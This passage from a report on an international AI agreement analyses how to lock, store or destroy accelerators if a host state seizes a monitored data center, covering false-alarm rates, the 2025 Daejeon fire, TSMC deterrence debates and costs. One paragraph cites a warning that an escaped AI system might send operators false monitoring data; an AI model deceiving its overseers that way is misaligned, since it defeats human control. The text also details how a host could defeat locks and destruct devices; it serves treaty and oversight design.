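5. **Confirmation of effect.** The parties find out how many accelerators still work. With the inspectors gone, they may have only satellite images of the cooling equipment, which can show whether a large cluster is running but not whether a few servers are.

If the first four steps take half an hour, two hours, six hours and half an hour, the total delay is nine hours, and the reference site can do 3.2 × 10^24 FLOP before anything stops it. That is about three times the MIRI draft's limit, but only about 3 percent of a 10^26 FLOP run.

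Most warning signs have innocent explanations, so the parties should agree beforehand on how to check each one.

| Warning sign | Innocent explanation | Quick check |
|---|---|---|
| All contact with the site stops | Cut cable, fire or power failure | Call the inspectors by satellite |
| Guards turn inspectors away | A real emergency, or a confused guard | Ask for entry at another gate within an hour |
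| Soldiers surround the site | Protection against terrorists or drones | See whether inspectors can still move freely |
| Power use jumps and stays high | A large new customer | Inspect the jobs that are running |
| The operator buys many spare parts | Expansion, or a bad batch of hardware | Count the spares on site |

People also miss warnings. When a South Korean government network failed in 2023, staff had turned off the alert window on their screens and didn't notice a 1:40 a.m. warning for nearly seven hours, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Went on Vacation Despite Knowing of Network Outage*.

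### Four ways to give the order

The parties could leave the decision to disable or destroy a cluster to people at the site, to an international body elsewhere, to several governments acting together, or to a device that acts when it loses contact. Each option can fail in different ways.

| Who or what decides | Coercion | Delay | Disagreement | Broken link |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On-site staff | Soldiers can threaten them and their families | Minutes, if they dare to act | Some may side with the host | No problem, since they are in the building |
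| Remote international body | The host can hold its inspectors hostage | Hours | Member governments may tell it to wait | Its order may not arrive |
| Several states jointly | The host can threaten or bribe each of them | Hours to weeks | The most likely failure | Their order may not arrive |
| Automatic action | Nobody to threaten | Only the waiting time set in advance | None | Sets it off by mistake |

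On-site staff know the most and can act fastest, but they have the most to lose. An international body is harder to threaten, though its director might hesitate to destroy a data center while a dozen of its inspectors are inside.

Joint decisions depend heavily on how many governments have to agree. Suppose each of five states has an 80 percent chance of approving action in time during a real seizure, and a 10 percent chance of approving it during a false alarm. If three approvals are enough, the group will act in 94 percent of real seizures and 0.9 percent of false alarms. If all five have to agree, it will almost never act by mistake, but it will act in only 33 percent of real seizures. If one of the five is the host, which can be expected to vote against action, the chance of getting three approvals from the other four is 82 percent. These figures assume that the states judge independently,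 but in practice they may all rely on the same inspector's report.

Automatic action avoids the arguments, but a host can defeat it by keeping the link working. Colgan and colleagues warn that an AI system that had escaped control might send its operators false monitoring data so that nobody realizes anything is wrong. A host could do the same with recorded camera footage. The "all is well" signal should therefore require a code from each inspector on duty. Each inspector should also have a second code that looks normal to a captor but tells the other parties that the inspector is under duress.

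Combining several authorities helps less than it seems to because, as Colgan and colleagues point out, a capable adversary would try to make every safeguard fail at once. A host planning a seizure might arrest the staff, cut the cables, offer one of the other governments a deal and announce that there has been a fire, all at the same time.

### False alarms and missed seizures

The parties can err by acting when there is no seizure (false activation) or by failing to act during one. Making one error less likely usually makes the other more likely, because a seizure and an accident can look the same at first. If a lock waits six hours instead of ten minutes after losing contact, many more harmless outages will end before it triggers, but a host that cuts the cable gets almost six more hours of computing.

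False alarms are a bigger problem than they may appear, because seizures are rare. Suppose that a host seizes a given site in 1 year out of 100, and that an alarm catches 95 percent of seizures and sounds falsely in 2 percent of the other years. All three figures are invented. Over 10,000 years of operation, counting every site together, there would be 100 seizures and 9,900 years without one. The alarm would sound for 95 of the seizures and in 198 of the quiet years:

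95 / (95 + 198) = 32 percent

Only about one alarm in three would be real, even though the alarm is quite accurate. If seizures happened once in 1,000 years instead, about one in 22 would be real.

The parties can check each alarm before acting. Suppose a check confirms 90 percent of real seizures and wrongly confirms 5 percent of false alarms. The table shows the results over the same 10,000 years.

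| Needed before acting | Seizures stopped, out of 100 | False activations | Share of activations that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm only | 95 | 198 | 32 percent |
| Alarm and one check | 86 | 10 | 90 percent |
| Alarm and two checks | 77 | 0.5 | More than 99 percent |

With 20 monitored sites, acting on the alarm alone would produce a false activation every two and a half years. Requiring one check first would reduce this to about one in 50 years, but would miss nine more seizures out of 100. The check has to be independent of the alarm, because if both depend on the same cable, an excavator that accidentally cuts it can set off both.

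### Lock first, destroy later

How sure the parties should be before they act depends on the harm each error does. If F is the harm from a false activation and M is the harm from missing a seizure, acting is worthwhile when the probability of a real seizure is above:

p = F / (F + M)

If missing a seizure is ten times as bad as wrongly destroying the site, p is 1/11, or about 9 percent. The 32 percent probability in the example would then justify destroying the site immediately, even though about two out of three such alarms are false.

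That conclusion holds only if the parties must destroy the hardware now or never. A lock lets them wait, because it keeps the host from using the hardware while others find out what happened. Its F is also much smaller, since a false activation interrupts operations instead of destroying the accelerators. If missing a seizure is 1,000 times as bad as wrongly locking the site, locking is worthwhile once the probability of a seizure reaches 0.1 percent.

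The speed of authority should therefore match how easily the parties can reverse the action. Locks may act automatically, while destruction needs stronger confirmation. A possible arrangement, with times that are only suggestions, is:

| Response | What sets it off | Who decides | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shorten new licenses from seven days to one | One unexplained warning sign | Any party | Issue longer licenses |
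| Lock the chips | Licenses run out | Nobody; it is automatic | Deliver new licenses |
| Arm the destruct fuses | Chips stay locked for 24 hours | Nobody; it is automatic | Deliver new licenses |
| Destroy individual chips | Someone opens an armed enclosure | Nobody; it is automatic | Impossible |
| Destroy the whole site | A confirmed seizure and signs that the locks are failing | Three of the four parties other than the host | Impossible |

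The design by Petrie and colleagues lets the authorities shorten the license renewal interval when a situation calls for it. Licenses that chips already hold stay valid until they expire, however, so shortening the interval works best if the warning comes several days before the seizure.

Any party could shorten licenses to harass a rival during a trade dispute, so any shortening should lapse after perhaps 48 hours unless two other parties support it.

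Arming the fuses only after a lockout prevents much accidental damage. If each of the 1,250 false alarms a year estimated earlier ruined the eight accelerators in its enclosure, the reference site would lose a tenth of its accelerators every year. During normal operation, a suspected break-in should only erase keys, which the parties can restore.

### The fire in Daejeon

No site has a system like this, so there is no accident record. The closest case is a fire that began on September 26, 2025, during work meant to improve safety at the National Information Resources Service, South Korea's government data center in Daejeon.

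After a 2022 fire at a commercial data center, managers recognized the danger of keeping lithium batteries in server rooms and decided to move them to the basement. A fire broke out during the move, and South Korea's state auditor published its findings on it in September 2026. According to Financial News' *BAI* (2026), the two contractors illegally passed on the work, which ended up with two companies that weren't registered for electrical work. Their workers took the battery racks apart without fully cutting the power or properly insulating the cable ends. The auditor presumed that sparks between two of the racks started the fire.

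국가인공지능전략위원회's *AI정부 인프라 거버넌스･혁신 추진방향* (2026), a plan from South Korea's national AI strategy committee, reports that the fire started at about 8:15 p.m., that staff cut the power to the room at 11:02 p.m., and that shutting down every system in the building took until 6:20 the next morning. It took this long even though the staff were turning off their own equipment and no soldiers were in the way. In the 2 hours and 47 minutes before the room lost power, the reference site could have reached 10^24 FLOP.

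The fire burned out one server room but stopped all 709 government systems in the building. Workers had to repair the cooling and clean dust from equipment in other rooms. They restored 693 systems on site by November 14 and the other 16 at a center in Daegu by December 30, 95 days after the fire. Recovery priorities were also a problem. Financial News reports that the center's manual set no target recovery times, and that 12 of the 58 most important systems took more than three weeks to restore.

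The data center first put the fire damage at 59.7 billion won ($44.4 million), based on the market value of what the fire destroyed. Replacing it would have cost 107 billion won. An analysis for the auditor raised the total to 351.1 billion won, which The Korea Times' *Subcontracting to unlicensed firms blamed for last year's data center fire* (2026) says includes social costs. A false activation of a denial measure could likewise cost far more than the hardware it ruins if many people depend on the site.

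Five months before the fire, an official refused a visit from fire inspectors because the server rooms were a security zone. During the fire, staff asked firefighters not to use water, for fear of damaging the equipment. The Asia Business Daily's *Financial Services Restored* reports that the gas extinguishing system discharged but didn't work on the batteries, which produce their own oxygen. Secrecy would be even tighter at a site with destruct devices, so the agreement should guarantee access for fire inspectors and require that the local fire department have a plan of what is in each hall.

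The fire also shows how an accident can resemble a seizure. The network equipment came back on at 11:25 a.m. on September 28, at least 29 hours after the shutdown. A device set to destroy hardware after 24 hours without contact would have ruined the servers that survived the fire, while locking the hardware would only have added some work to the recovery.

### Other ways to have an accident

**Electrical faults and batteries.** The backup batteries in tamper sensors would be much smaller than the ones in Daejeon, but one enclosure per server would mean 12,500 batteries, which technicians would have to replace regularly. Electrical destruct devices are more dangerous because they have to store enough energy to ruin a chip. Technicians need a way to discharge them before opening a server, which also gives the host a way to disarm them.

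**Coolant leaks.** Every time technicians remove and return a liquid-cooled server, they disconnect and reconnect its hoses. If each server has two couplings and one coupling in 1,000 leaks afterward, reassembling the reference site would cause 25 leaks. The leak rate is a guess. A leak could damage the servers below, and if it reached a sensor cable, it might also look like tampering.

One worker in Daejeon had first-degree burns to the face and arms, according to The Asia Business Daily. Some ways of destroying hardware could injure far more people if a false activation happened during a working day. Destruct devices at a staffed site should therefore be unable to injure someone standing next to the server.

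**Insider sabotage.** Suppose 200 people can each set off the destruct system alone, and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of doing so out of anger, illness or loyalty to someone else. Together they add a 2 percent yearly chance of losing the site, as high as the false-alarm rate in the earlier example. Requiring two people would cut this to about 0.02 percent if they acted independently, but one could persuade the other. It would also let a host prevent the destruction by arresting only one of the two.

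**Attack on the trigger system.** A hacker might set off the trigger by stealing the codes or imitating the warning signs. If two rivals had agreed to destroy any site that lost contact, a third country that stood to gain could wreck $3 billion of accelerators by cutting cables and jamming satellites, and each rival might blame the other. The separate tamper response in the design by Petrie and colleagues reduces this danger. A host might also disable the trigger months before a seizure, which would be harder to notice.

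Regular drills would reveal some of these faults. The plan from 국가인공지능전략위원회 describes how South Korea's nuclear power company practices for disasters by cutting the power to its headquarters without warning. A monitored site could let the licenses in one hall expire once a year, then time how long it takes to restore them. Drills interrupt service, so operators will be tempted to skip them.

### Does the threat of destruction deter?

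Nobody knows whether preparing to destroy a cluster would deter anyone from seizing it, but governments and researchers have argued for years about a similar threat to destroy TSMC's most advanced factories, which are in Taiwan.

*Broken Nest* (McKinney and Harris, 2021) proposed that Taiwan threaten to destroy TSMC's plants if China invaded. The title comes from a Chinese proverb that asks how any eggs can stay whole under a broken nest. McKinney and Harris argued that the United States could no longer be sure of stopping an invasion. A Chinese analyst with navy connections had told them that China aimed to succeed within 14 hours and expected the United States and Japan to need 24 hours to respond. They reasoned that even if other countries couldn't arrive in time, they could help make what China seized worthless.

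"Broken Nest: Deterring China from Invading Taiwan" acknowledges that China might not believe Taiwan would destroy its own most valuable industry, and suggests an automatic mechanism that would start once someone had confirmed an invasion. It also cites Sweden, which threatened to destroy its iron mines if Germany invaded during the Second World War. Germany never invaded, but Sweden also kept selling it ore, so the threat may have made little difference.

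Elbridge Colby, whom Donald Trump later nominated for a senior defense post, wrote in 2023 that it would be "insane" to let China take TSMC untouched, according to Data Center Dynamics.

Critics mostly doubt that chips matter enough to sway China's decision on whether to invade. In *Broken Nest*, a podcast named after the article, Cliff (2022) summarizes a reply by Eric Chan of the US Air Force, who argued that losing the chip industry would be a minor loss compared with the war itself. Cliff agrees, noting that China's exports to the United States and Japan alone were worth over $600 billion a year. He adds that unification would be almost entirely symbolic, so nobody can calculate how much China's leaders would sacrifice for it. Even so, he thinks that anything that increases what China would lose by invading can only help deter an invasion.

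The Council on Foreign Relations' *Threatening to Destroy TSMC Is Unnecessary and Counterproductive* also objects that the threat gives Chinese propagandists material and could weaken Taiwan's will to resist. It argues that the threat is unnecessary because TSMC's factories can't operate for long without American and allied equipment and support. The National Interest's *Can America Prevent a Chinese Invasion of Taiwan?* adds that Taiwan's own military would need the chips during a war.

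In *Coming Full Circle on Semiconductor Deterrence*, McKinney (2024) replied that Chinese engineers would probably get the factories working well enough eventually, as they had already done with an older generation of chipmaking machines. By then a less destructive option had appeared. In May 2024, Bloomberg reported that the Dutch company ASML could remotely disable its most advanced chipmaking machines in Taiwan. Bloomberg's sources were anonymous, and ASML, TSMC and the Dutch trade ministry declined to comment, according to the South China Morning Post's *TSMC and ASML can remotely disable chip-making equipment*.

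McKinney prefers this "soft kill" because it could stop all the machines almost at once, and because a third country's involvement makes the threat more believable. But he notes that Taiwan connects to the internet through fifteen fiber-optic cables, and the shutdown command might not arrive if China cut them before invading. He concludes that the threat strengthens deterrence only slightly, and that the effect is hard to measure. China hasn't invaded Taiwan, but it hadn't before 2021 either, so the absence of an invasion doesn't prove that the threat works.

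### Why an AI cluster is a different kind of prize

The strongest criticisms of the Taiwan plan are much weaker for AI clusters. China wants Taiwan for reasons that have little to do with chips, whereas a host that seizes a cluster presumably wants to use it. Suppose a working cluster is worth V to the host, seizing it costs K in sanctions and other punishment, and the denial measures work with probability q. The host gains from a seizure if:

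(1 − q) × V > K

If V is 10 and K is 2, the measures deter a seizure once the host believes that q is above 80 percent. In Taiwan, destroying the factories would remove only a small part of V, so even perfect destruction might not change the decision.

Withholding support, the alternative the Council on Foreign Relations prefers, would also do less against the seizure of an AI cluster than against the seizure of a chip factory. A factory needs a steady supply of foreign parts and service, but an unlocked cluster can finish a 10^26 FLOP run in 11.6 days without any service from Nvidia.

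McKinney warns that if export controls keep China from making or buying advanced chips, it may see taking Taiwan's chip industry by force as its only way to catch up. A treaty that halted chip production would likewise make existing clusters more tempting to seize. This would raise V, so the parties would need a higher q to deter a seizure.

### How a host might respond to visible preparations

A host that knows about denial measures may refuse them, disarm them or seize the site before they are ready.

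Most governments would probably refuse to let foreigners install destruct devices in their most valuable data centers, especially if a rival might set them off to gain an advantage. Domestic politics would make acceptance harder. McKinney describes a disinformation campaign that claimed the United States planned to "blow up TSMC" and almost always left out that this would happen only after an invasion. Opponents of an AI agreement could run a similar campaign about bombs in the server rooms. Locks would be easier to accept, and each side might tolerate devices on its own soil if the other side had them too.

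A host that accepts the devices can study them, since its technicians work beside them every day. The more the parties reveal to make the threat believable, the easier the devices become to disarm. The parties could publish the results of random tests but keep some details secret, such as which chips have which version of a lock. That secrecy conflicts with the open designs that Petrie and colleagues want.

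Installation creates a dangerous period. If the parties equipped one of the reference site's ten halls each month, after five months the host would still have 50,000 unprotected accelerators, enough for a 10^26 FLOP run in 23 days. The host's chances of a successful seizure would fall every month, so a government that was undecided might conclude that it had to act now. The parties can avoid this by installing and testing the devices before the accelerators arrive, or by moving the accelerators out of a working site until every hall is ready.

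A crisis can create the same pressure at a finished site. If the other parties suddenly shorten the licenses, the host may expect a lockout and seize the site while the current licenses still work. Shortening licenses at random several times a year would make a shorter license look less like a sign of something worse, although the operator would have to handle the extra renewals.

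## Comparing the measures by delay, cost and risk

Most of the cost of these measures comes from accelerators sitting idle. Keeping half of the reference site's accelerators in storage costs about $720 million a year in lost work, whereas crates, guards and locks together cost a few tens of millions. The parties should therefore agree early on whether the accelerators would otherwise have been in use.

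### What an idle accelerator costs

At the 2025 price of $31,250 each, the site's 100,000 accelerators cost about $3.1 billion. A new H100 still cost about $31,000 in October 2026, and a used one $25,000 to $35,000, according to CloudZero (2026), a company that sells software for tracking cloud costs.

One way to estimate the cost of idle chips is to spread their purchase price over their service life. Cooper (2026) reports in *Hyperscaler depreciation* that large cloud companies now assume five or six years for their servers. Leaving half the site idle would cost about $310 million a year if the chips last five years, or $260 million if they last six.

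The hardware can last longer than that. *How Long Does a GPU Last?* (Zeoli, 2026) puts its physical life at seven to nine years, and *What happens to old AI chips?* (Ma, 2025) cites analysts who say Google still runs seven- and eight-year-old AI chips at full load. Spread over eight years, the idle half would cost only $195 million a year. But *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?* (Rajgopal, 2026) points out that assuming a longer life lowers the yearly expense without changing anything real.

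Rent is a better measure because it shows what users would have paid for the work. Zeoli assumes that an H100 works 6,132 hours a year, or 70 percent of the time, and costs $0.40 an hour for power and space. In mid-October 2026, H100s actually rented for $2.74 an hour, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). Each idle accelerator therefore loses:

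6,132 × ($2.74 − $0.40) = about $14,350 a year

For 50,000 accelerators, that is $717 million. This includes the $310 million purchase cost, because the rent has to cover the price of the chips. The remaining $405 million is the value of the lost service beyond what the chips cost.

Rents change quickly. 정 (2026), in *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑*, reports a 22 percent rise in one month. One-year contracts had fallen to $1.70 an hour in October 2025, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*, while the median advertised price a year later was $3.53. The idle half would lose about $400 million a year at the lower price and $960 million at the higher one. A treaty would also affect rents, but it is hard to guess in which direction, since banning large training runs reduces demand for chips and limiting production reduces supply.

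Newer chips cost more to leave idle. Nvidia's B200 does about 2.5 times as much training work as an H100, so 20,000 of them match 50,000 H100s. In late November a B200 rented for $9.52 an hour, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). At 70 percent use, the 20,000 B200s would bring in $1.17 billion a year before running costs, compared with $840 million for the H100s, so an owner with both kinds would lose less revenue by storing the H100s.

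### Replacing hardware during a memory shortage

If there is a 1 percent chance each year that a false activation destroys all 100,000 accelerators, the expected loss is about $31 million a year in chips alone. The actual loss depends on what else the accident ruins and on the market for replacements at the time.

| What the owner has to replace | Total | Expected yearly loss at a 1 percent chance |
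|---|---|---|
| Accelerators, at $31,250 each | $3.1 billion | $31 million |
| Complete eight-chip servers, at $285,000 each | $3.6 billion | $36 million |
| Accelerators, servers, network and storage, at 2026 memory prices | $4.5 billion | $45 million |
| Accelerators at the highest past price for used ones | $5.0 billion | $50 million |

The server price comes from CloudZero and is probably too low, because it leaves about $37,000 for everything except the accelerators, and a full set of server memory alone would have cost about $48,000 at the September price used earlier. The $4.5 billion estimate starts from Zeoli's $40,000 per accelerator in 2023, including its share of the other equipment, and adds the rise in server-memory prices since October 2025. The last row uses the $50,000 that some used H100s fetched in mid-2024, according to Philpot's *Used GPUs for AI*.

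Higher prices account for almost all of the growth in memory revenue. Revenue from DRAM, the type of memory used in servers and accelerators, rose 369 percent in a year while shipments rose only about 4 percent, according to TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets*. The average price must have risen to about 4.5 times its earlier level. TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) forecasts that memory will take 68 percent of large cloud companies' capital spending in 2027, up from 47 percent in 2026.

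The reference site's server memory, priced above at $600 million, would have cost about $110 million in October 2025. Under the quarterly forecasts in EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026), it would cost between $710 million and $900 million by the end of 2027.

High-bandwidth memory adds less. The same forecasts put the newest type at $3 to $5.50 per gigabit in 2027. An H100 has 640 gigabits of an older type, which would cost $1,900 to $3,500 at those prices, or roughly a tenth of the accelerator's price.

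The shortage therefore matters most for accidents that ruin whole servers, such as fires and floods. Fuses that destroy only the accelerators would leave the $600 million of server memory intact.

Replacement would also be slow. Industry sources cited in *DRAM price gains fall short as supply shrinks up to 50%* (Han, 2026) expect leading manufacturers' DRAM supply to shrink by 30 to 50 percent for two or three quarters. If the whole site waited 26 to 40 weeks for new accelerators, as buyers of the B300 do, it would lose another $0.7 billion to $1.1 billion of service. Renting elsewhere might not be possible. SemiAnalysis found in early 2026 that customers had already booked all the new capacity due before late summer.

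### Four packages

The parties could choose among these combinations for the reference site:

- **Open site:** All 100,000 accelerators run, with inspectors but no denial measures.
- **Storage:** Half of the accelerators run. The other 50,000 are in another country, since accelerators are the only essential part that a host can't quickly replace.
- **Storage and locks:** The same, with seven-day licenses and tamper-responsive enclosures on all the accelerators.
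- **Storage, locks and destruction:** The same again, with a prepared destruct device for every accelerator.

The table shows how much more each package costs per year than the open site, in millions of dollars. Only the first two rows use market prices. The others are estimates, and some are little better than guesses.

| Yearly cost | Storage | Storage and locks | Storage, locks and destruction | Basis |
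|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase cost of idle chips | 312 | 312 | 312 | 2025 price, five-year life |
| Other lost service | 405 | 405 | 405 | October 2026 rent |
| Storage and transport | 5 | 5 | 5 | Estimate: one round trip in five years |
| Handling damage | 6 | 6 | 6 | Estimate: each round trip ruins 2 percent |
| Extra guards and inspectors | 13 | 13 | 13 | Estimate: 50 guards and 20 inspectors |
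| Locks and licensing staff | – | 28 | 28 | Estimate: $5,000 per server, plus $15 million a year |
| False lockouts | – | 6 | 6 | Estimate: one three-day lockout a year |
| Destruct devices and tests | – | – | 13 | Estimate: $200 per accelerator, plus 300 tests a year |
| Accidental destruction | – | – | 17 | Estimate: 1 percent chance a year |
| **Total** | **741** | **775** | **805** | |

Accidental destruction costs $17 million here instead of $31 million because only the 50,000 working accelerators are at the site. The owner could also bring the stored ones back as replacements. The estimate allows two months for that, during which the site would lose about $120 million of service.

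Storage might save a little on repairs. Zeoli cites a cluster whose operators replaced H100s at a rate of 0.82 percent a year. At that rate, half the site would need 410 replacement accelerators a year, costing $13 million. Avoiding that cost would roughly pay for the guards, but the rate is based on only about two failed H100s, so the table omits the saving.

The low delays in the next table assume a prepared host, which recovers the stored accelerators and gets them working in 10 days, breaks the locks after 14 days and has disabled the destruct devices beforehand. The high delays assume that the host never recovers the stored accelerators, the locks hold for 180 days and the devices destroy 99 percent of the working accelerators. In both cases the host seizes the site just after a license renewal. All of these figures are estimates.

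| Package | Added delay, 10^24 FLOP | Added delay, 10^26 FLOP | Yearly cost | Accident exposure | What defeats it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open site | None | None | None | Ordinary accidents | The seizure itself |
| Storage | 2.8 hours | 5 to 11.6 days | $741 million | $1.6 billion of chips lost in transit or storage | The storing country gives the chips back |
| Storage and locks | 2.8 hours | 10.5 to 185 days | $775 million | Also lockouts, at $2 million a day | One flaw opens every lock |
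| Storage, locks and destruction | 2.8 hours | 10.5 days to 4.9 years | $805 million | Also $1.6 billion of working chips | The host disables the devices before the seizure |

Storing half the site's accelerators delays a 10^24 FLOP run by only about 2.8 hours. The full site needs 2.8 hours and the half still running needs about 5.6, so the host can finish the run without the stored accelerators, however far away they are.

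The locks don't help with that run either, because the licenses have up to seven days left. An order to destroy the site also wouldn't help if it took the nine hours estimated earlier. But if the locks cancel licenses when a chip loses power, inspectors could add 14 to 180 days to even the smallest run by cutting the power as they left.

Storing half the accelerators delays a 10^26 FLOP run by at most 11.6 days, however well the other country guards them. If the host gets them back before the run finishes, the delay is half the time it waited, because the rest of the site kept working.

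The 4.9 years in the last row depend on untested devices, and the most reliable kind can't go into existing H100s.

### Cost per added day

The yearly cost divided by the added delay is what the parties pay each year for each extra day they would have if a seizure happened. The last row is a fifth option, in which all 100,000 accelerators have locks and keep running.

| Package | Yearly cost per added day, prepared host | Yearly cost per added day, unprepared host |
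|---|---|---|
| Storage | $148 million | $64 million |
| Storage and locks | $74 million | $4.2 million |
| Storage, locks and destruction | $77 million | $0.5 million |
| Locks only | $5.7 million | $0.2 million |

Locks alone cost about $40 million a year, including $12 million for one three-day lockout of the whole site, and delay a 10^26 FLOP run by 7 to 173 days. Storage would cost another $735 million a year and add 3.5 to 11.6 days of delay, which is very poor value for chips that have paying users.

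The half-and-half split is part of the problem. Let K be the yearly value of the whole site's work, T the time the intact site needs for the run, and r the share of accelerators still running. If the stored accelerators never come back, storage costs (1 − r) × K and adds T × (1 − r) / r to the run. Ignoring guards and transport, the cost of each added day is:

K × r / T

With K at $1.43 billion and T at 11.6 days, each day of added delay costs an average of $62 million a year when half the site is running, but only $8 million when 6.4 percent is. The cost per day falls as the parties store more accelerators, because each further reduction slows the remaining cluster by a larger proportion, but the total cost rises. Meeting the one-month target would leave 38,600 accelerators running and cost about $880 million a year in lost work. The six-month target would cost $1.34 billion a year, nearly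 everything the site earns.

The destruction package's low cost per day of delay is somewhat misleading, because delay beyond the time other governments need to respond is worth little. If they can act within six months, they gain nothing from the next four years of delay.

### Changing the assumptions

The low and high estimates differ mostly in how well the host has prepared. If its engineers already know how to open the locks, they can do so before the licenses expire. If the host also gets the stored accelerators back in 10 days and disables the destruct devices, each of the three packages that use storage would add only five days of delay.

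A host government might not need the stored accelerators, because it could buy used chips and hide them before an agreement took effect. SiliconANGLE's *Compute Exchange opens secondary market for used Nvidia H100 and A100 GPUs* (2026) reports that buyers have asked for quantities from hundreds to tens of thousands. The host could buy 50,000 through several companies for perhaps $1.5 billion. If it could install them within four days of the seizure, storage would add only two days of delay. An estimate of the delay from storage should therefore begin with a count of the chips the host bought before the agreement.

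**The size of the run.** The next table uses the high estimates for each package.

| Forbidden run | Open site | Added by storage | Added by storage and locks | Added by storage, locks and destruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 2.8 hours | 2.8 hours | 2.8 hours | 2.8 hours |
| 10^25 FLOP | 28 hours | 28 hours | 28 hours | 28 hours |
| 10^26 FLOP | 11.6 days | 11.6 days | 185 days | 4.9 years |
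| 10^27 FLOP | 116 days | 116 days | 289 days | About 60 years |

Unless the parties shorten the licenses or cut the power, the host has to break the locks only for runs larger than about 3 × 10^25 FLOP, which is what half the site can do in seven days. For smaller runs, the parties are paying for locks that add no delay. Storage alone costs less per added day against larger runs, falling from $6.4 billion for a 10^24 FLOP run to $6.4 million for a 10^27 FLOP run.

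In the destruction package, a 0.1 percent yearly chance of false activation costs about $2 million a year, and a 10 percent chance costs about $170 million. Even the second figure is much less than the cost of the idle half, but it covers only the owner's losses. After the Daejeon fire, the final damage estimate, which included social costs, was almost six times the data center's first estimate. At the same ratio, a 1 percent chance of losing the working half would cost about $90 million a year.

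Mistaken lockouts are much cheaper. If the working half locked every month and took three days to restart each time, the lockouts would cost about $70 million a year, although users would probably leave long before the year ended.

### Choosing for an idle reserve

Some accelerators would be idle with or without a denial measure, for instance because inspectors can't tell what the chips are doing. In that case the $717 million is a cost of the agreement rather than of the measure. Storing the chips abroad adds only about $24 million a year for transport, damage and guards, or about $2 million for each day of delay it adds to a 10^26 FLOP run.

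Storage is the best of the four packages for such a reserve. If every accelerator at the site is idle, the parties should send all of them abroad. The host would then have to get accelerators before it could start even a 10^24 FLOP run. Locks are a sensible addition if the storing countries might give in to pressure, because the host would also have to break the locks after the accelerators arrived. Destruct devices add little when the accelerators are already stored in another country.

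The owner could instead destroy the surplus beforehand, with inspectors watching. This removes the risk that a storing country gives the accelerators back. The work need not be rushed, and the crew described earlier, with its shredders, could destroy 50,000 accelerators in about 35 hours. Destruction also saves the $24 million a year, or $120 million over five years. If the accelerators would otherwise stay in storage for all five years, destroying them is cheaper when the owner expects to get less than about $2,400 for each one at the end.

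But the owner gives up a lot if the chips could be sold or used sooner. At CloudZero's prices, 50,000 used H100s are worth $1.25 billion to $1.75 billion. The true figure may be lower. IntuitionLabs warns that such prices can be indicative ranges based on suppliers' quotes rather than completed sales, and a sale this large would push the price down. Selling the surplus to monitored sites in other countries would recover some money and take the chips away from the host, but it would make those sites more tempting to seize.

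Destroying half of one site would cause a much shorter delay than the decade or more that Scher and colleagues expect rebuilding to take if the world gives up its AI chips and the industry that makes them. To meet the six-month target against a 10^26 FLOP run, the owner would have to destroy 93,600 accelerators that cost $2.9 billion.

Destroying chips beforehand therefore suits old ones that nobody expects to use again. Storage is better for chips that the parties may later allow back into service, especially since Nvidia has moved production to newer models and the world's stock of H100s can only shrink.

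### Choosing for a working facility

None of the four packages suits a site whose accelerators are busy with permitted work. The parties should use the locks from the third package without the storage. If they insist on one of the four unchanged, storage and locks is the best choice, because it adds up to 185 days of delay and costs only about 5 percent more than storage alone.

Destruct devices would roughly double the cost of protecting a fully working site. They would add about $53 million a year to the $40 million for locks, including the cost of the devices, their tests and a 1 percent yearly chance of losing about $4 billion in chips and service. They are most useful if the locks are mediocre. Suppose the locks hold for 60 days. Without destruct devices, the host would finish a 10^26 FLOP run after about 65 days. If the devices ruined 99 percent of the accelerators as the host's engineers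 tried to open them, it would need about 17 months.

If the locks are likely to hold for six months, destruct devices mostly add a risk of accidents. If the host can disable both the locks and the devices before the seizure, the parties pay $93 million a year for no protection. They should therefore start with locks, pay independent teams to attack them, and consider destruct devices only for new accelerators with tested fuses inside.
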